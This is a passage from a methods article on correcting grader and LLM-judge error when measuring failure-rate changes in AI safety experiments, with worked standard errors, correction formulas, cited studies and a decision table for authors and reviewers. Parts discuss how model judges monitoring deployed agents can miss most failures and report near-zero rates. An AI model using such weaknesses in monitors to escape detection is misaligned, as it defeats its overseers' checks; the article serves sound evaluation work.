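Another shortcut uses the human label wherever there is one and the grader's verdict everywhere else. With 20% of each condition labelled, this removes only 20% of the bias, and the measured effect is still about +5.7. The solution in both cases is to correct each condition separately. Mozer points out that separate corrections are also needed when one model scores everything.

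### How precise the corrected effect is

With 1,000 outputs and 200 labels per condition, the corrections differ in how much they get out of the same labels:

| Method | Judge on baseline, rule on treated | Judge on both |
|---|---|---|
| Rogan–Gladen | 4.9 | 3.9 |
| Difference estimator | 3.9 | 3.4 |
| Difference estimator, weighted | 3.4 | 3.2 |
| Human labels alone | 4.3 | 4.3 |

The figures are standard errors of the effect, in percentage points. They assume that people label a random subset of the 1,000 outputs and make no mistakes. For the difference estimator, the variance in each condition is

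p(1 − p)/N + s² × (1/n − 1/N),

where p is the real failure rate, N the number of outputs, n the number of labels and s² the variance of the difference between the human label and the grader's verdict. For the judge on the baseline, s² is 0.098 and the variance is 0.00060. For the rule on the treated outputs, s² is 0.188 and the variance is 0.00091. The square root of their sum is 0.039, or 3.9 points. The rule is wrong about 24% of the treated outputs and the judge about 10%, which is why putting the judge on both conditions lowers the standard error to 3.4. With labels alone, the variances are 0.21/200 and 0.16/200, which gives 4.3.

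All these methods estimate the true effect of −10, and using the mixed scores can modestly improve precision. The plain difference estimator gives a 95% interval of about −17.6 to −2.4 with them, compared with −18.4 to −1.6 from the labels alone. The Rogan–Gladen formula, however, does worse with the mixed scores than using the labels alone.

The weighted version, called PPI++, gives less weight to a grader that predicts the labels poorly. In this example, it would give a weight of 0.75 to the judge's baseline verdicts and 0.44 to the rule's treated verdicts. A team using labels alone would need about 320 labels per condition, instead of 200, to match PPI++'s standard error of 3.4.

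Lee and colleagues work out when the Rogan–Gladen correction beats human labels alone, assuming the team can run the judge on unlimited outputs. For a judge with a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 10%, the correction is better only when the real failure rate is between about 17% and 83%. Many safety tests have failure rates below 17%, so a team with that judge may get a better answer by reporting only the failure rate from the human audit. Lee and colleagues also tested seven judges on Chatbot Arena, a collection of human votes between pairs of model replies, and none was accurate enough for the correction to beat human labels alone.

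### Borrowed error rates

Unlike the difference estimator, which needs labels from the condition it corrects, the Rogan–Gladen formula can use error rates measured on outputs with a quite different failure rate, as long as the grader's error rates on failures and on acceptable outputs are each the same in both sets. That makes it tempting to take the error rates from a published validation study.

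*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) did something similar in a study of peer reviews. On labelled pairs, a classifier that looks for similar comments in different reviews correctly identified 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 others. The researchers used these rates to correct its results on 65,704 pairs, including comparisons between two human reviewers, although none of the labelled pairs were of that type. They call it "a plausible but untested assumption" that the rates apply to those comparisons too. Anyone who applies error rates from one type of comparison to another should also say when that assumption is untested.

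*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) gives an example where the assumption is false. Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B answered biology questions with known answers, and Mistral Large judged their responses. Gemma's true accuracy was 4.8 points higher than Qwen's. Mistral's TPR − FPR was 0.38 on Qwen's answers but only 0.09 on Gemma's.

| Method | Estimated lead for Gemma (points) | 95% interval |
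|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected judge | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Rogan–Gladen, shared error rates | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate error rates | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| Weighted difference estimator, separate labels | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

No formula can correct for a judge that can hardly tell right answers from wrong ones. Correcting with shared error rates made the answer much worse than leaving it uncorrected. Using separate error rates removed the false confidence, but it involved dividing by a number close to zero, which made the interval too wide to be useful. The weighted difference estimator got the direction right but missed the true value.

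A shared correction can also mislead when the models' error rates look alike. On mathematics questions the two models were almost tied, and the intervals for the difference in TPR − FPR included zero, yet the shared correction gave Qwen a confident lead of 8.9 points with the same judge. Fiedler advises authors to report both error rates for each model, with intervals, and to weaken their claim when TPR − FPR is low or differs between models. He also advises against choosing an estimator because its result is favorable. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) had already found the weighted difference estimator more precise than Rogan–Gladen, so it is the sensible default for a team with labels from both conditions.

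The labelled sample must include outputs that the grader passed. Farahat (2026), in *Who Is the Regression About?*, gives an example from economics in which a language model marked which of 35,618 job postings were remote. It wrongly marked fewer than 1% of the non-remote postings, so a check of only the marked postings would have made it look excellent. But it missed 55% of the remote jobs, and the ones it missed tended to be better paid. As a result, the estimated pay gap between remote and other jobs was nearly 40% too small. In a safety experiment, a team that rereads only the flagged failures would likewise miss any failures that its grader passed.

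### Reporting a range

If nobody can label the outputs, the team may still know roughly how accurate its graders are. It should then report the effect for every plausible level of accuracy instead of picking one.

Suppose the rule's FPR is between 0.25 and 0.35, and the other error rates are known. The corrected treated rate is (43.6% − 25%) / 0.73 = 25.5% at an FPR of 0.25, and (43.6% − 35%) / 0.63 = 13.7% at 0.35. With a baseline of 30%, the intervention lowers the rate by about 4.5 to 16.3 points, so it helps at every FPR in this range.

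That conclusion depends on knowing the judge's error rates exactly. If the judge's FPR could be anything from 0.05 to 0.15, the baseline lies between 25.3% and 34.1% and the effect between +0.1 and −20.5, so the direction is no longer certain. An interval that also included sampling noise would be wider still.

A wide range can still be useful. *Bounding Infection Prevalence by Bounding Selectivity and Accuracy of Tests* (2020) applied this kind of analysis to data from early in the COVID-19 pandemic, when test accuracy was uncertain. The bounds were enough to contradict some of the bolder claims made at the time.

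### How much error would overturn the result

Running the same calculation in reverse gives the grader error rate that would overturn the conclusion. In the worked example, the corrected result shows a benefit from the intervention. The effect would be zero only if the real treated rate were 30%, which would require the rule to have an FPR of 20.3%. If people labelled 200 treated outputs and found the expected 30% FPR among 160 acceptable ones, the 95% interval would run from about 23% to 37%, which narrowly excludes 20.3%.

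A team with uncorrected scores can check whether grader error could explain its result. A grader's net error is its false alarms minus its missed failures, as a share of all outputs. If the net error is 15 points higher at baseline than after treatment, a measured 15-point fall in the failure rate reflects no real change. The team can then judge whether its two graders could plausibly differ that much, ideally using some labelled outputs.

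Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, carried out this kind of analysis on a large scale, using conversation logs from 15 deployed models to estimate whether users leave after a model refuses a request. A GPT-5.4 mini judge labelled each first reply as a refusal or not. OpenAI's content filter blocked some of the calls to the judge, so WildGuard, an open classifier, labelled those replies instead. Where both graders gave a label, they agreed 89% of the time.

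Unlike a safety experiment, *RAW* uses the grader to label the treatment, which is the refusal. The outcome is whether the user sends another message. Grader errors therefore put conversations in the wrong group. If the errors are unrelated to what the user does next, they shrink the effect toward zero without reversing it, but related errors can reverse it, for example if the grader tends to mistake a certain kind of helpful reply for a refusal and users seldom respond to such replies.

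Kireyev first repeated the whole analysis with WildGuard as the only grader. For three dated versions of GPT-4, the estimated drop in the share of users who continued shrank from 17.4, 13.4 and 9.8 percentage points to 13.8, 11.8 and 6.8. The large effects remained, but several small ones didn't. The effect for one base model, Llama 13B, changed from +0.3 points to −2.4 and became statistically significant.

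The second step was to calculate what share of the supposed refusals would have to be ordinary answers for each effect to vanish, assuming the worst case, in which none of the users who received those answers came back. This share is one minus the ratio of the observed return rate to the return rate expected without refusals. If 45% of refused users return and 60% would have returned without a refusal, the share is 1 − 45/60 = 25%. For the seven statistically significant effects in the main analysis, this share ranged from 24% to 51%, at least twice the share of supposed refusals that WildGuard labelled as answers.

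Kireyev also tested the formula by flipping labels and rerunning the full analysis for two of the models. The effects vanished earlier than predicted, in one case at 17.6% instead of 31.5%. That was still 3.9 times the observed disagreement. Even so, a team that relies on such a formula should leave a generous margin. The margin was smaller for mistakes in the other direction, where refusals were labelled as answers. For three of the seven effects, the critical share was only 1.2 to 1.5 times the observed disagreement.

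For a safety experiment, the equivalent of the first step is to score both conditions with each grader and report both effects, though both graders can make the same mistake.

### When only the published rates remain

A reader who has only two percentages from two papers can't recover the size of the effect. Its direction can sometimes be determined. Schultzberg shows that when error rates differ between conditions, the resulting distortion is at most the larger of the differences in TPR and FPR. If the measured fall in failures is bigger than that, failures really did fall, apart from sampling noise.

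In the 200-reply example, a phrase list reported 60% before training and a perfect judge reported 10% after it. Their FPRs differ by 40 points and their TPRs by 10, so changing graders can distort the comparison by at most 40 points. At least 10 points of the 50-point fall must therefore be real, and the true fall was 30. A reader who doesn't know the error rates has to estimate how far they could plausibly differ, and should err on the high side. On one translation attack, a phrase list and a model judge gave success rates more than 90 points apart, so for outputs of that kind, the change of grader could explain almost any published fall.

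Papers that report relative reductions need a different version of the rule. According to VanderWeele and Li (2018), in *Simple Sensitivity Analysis for Differential Measurement Error*, the true ratio between two groups is at least the observed ratio divided by the strength of the measurement difference. Here that strength is how many times more likely one grader is than the other to flag an output of the same true status. Suppose the failure rate falls from 60% to 10%, a ratio of six. If the phrase list is at most three times as likely as the judge to flag an output, whether or not the output is a real failure, then real failures at least halved. But if the phrase list has a false positive rate of 40% and the judge has one of 5%, the strength is at least eight, and the observed ratio no longer shows that failures fell.

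Reported failure rates near zero are the least informative. *Catching One in Five* (2026), which studies model judges that check AI agents in live use, concludes that a judge's rate of 0% puts no limit on the real rate without human labels. If a grader catches one failure in five and never raises a false alarm, a reported rate of 2% means a real rate of 10%. When a paper reports zero failures but not the grader's true positive rate, the model may be very safe or the grader may be very weak.

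If a study scored its own baseline and defence with the same grader, that comparison is still usable. A reader can quote the fall from baseline to defence and leave out the comparison with the other study.

### A decision table for authors and reviewers

Authors should first check that both graders were meant to apply the same failure criterion, then use the first row that fits their case. If the graders were meant to apply different criteria, only the first two rows apply, because the others correct for errors and can't convert one definition of failure into another.

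| What is available | What authors should do | What they may claim | What reviewers should ask for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs from both conditions | Rescore everything with one grader, chosen in advance, and audit a sample from each condition | Direction and size, if the audit finds no serious distortion | The old result, the new result and the exact version of the grader |
| Treated outputs and the grader that scored the baseline | Run that grader on the treated outputs | An effect on that grader's scale | Evidence that the grader, requests and number of replies match |
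| Some outputs from either condition, and both graders | Score a random bridge sample with both graders | An effect on one grader's scale, with a wider interval | The source of the bridge sample and the gap found on it |
| Human labels on a random sample from each condition, but no way to rescore | Correct each condition separately with the difference estimator | Direction and size under the failure criterion | Labels on flagged and passed outputs, and no pooled correction |
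| Error rates known only roughly, or from another study | Apply Rogan–Gladen across the plausible values | A range, and a direction if the whole range agrees | The reason for each limit, and the error that would overturn the result |
| Two published rates and nothing else | Name both graders and compare the gap with the largest plausible difference in their error rates | At most a direction | Removal of any claim about the size of the effect |
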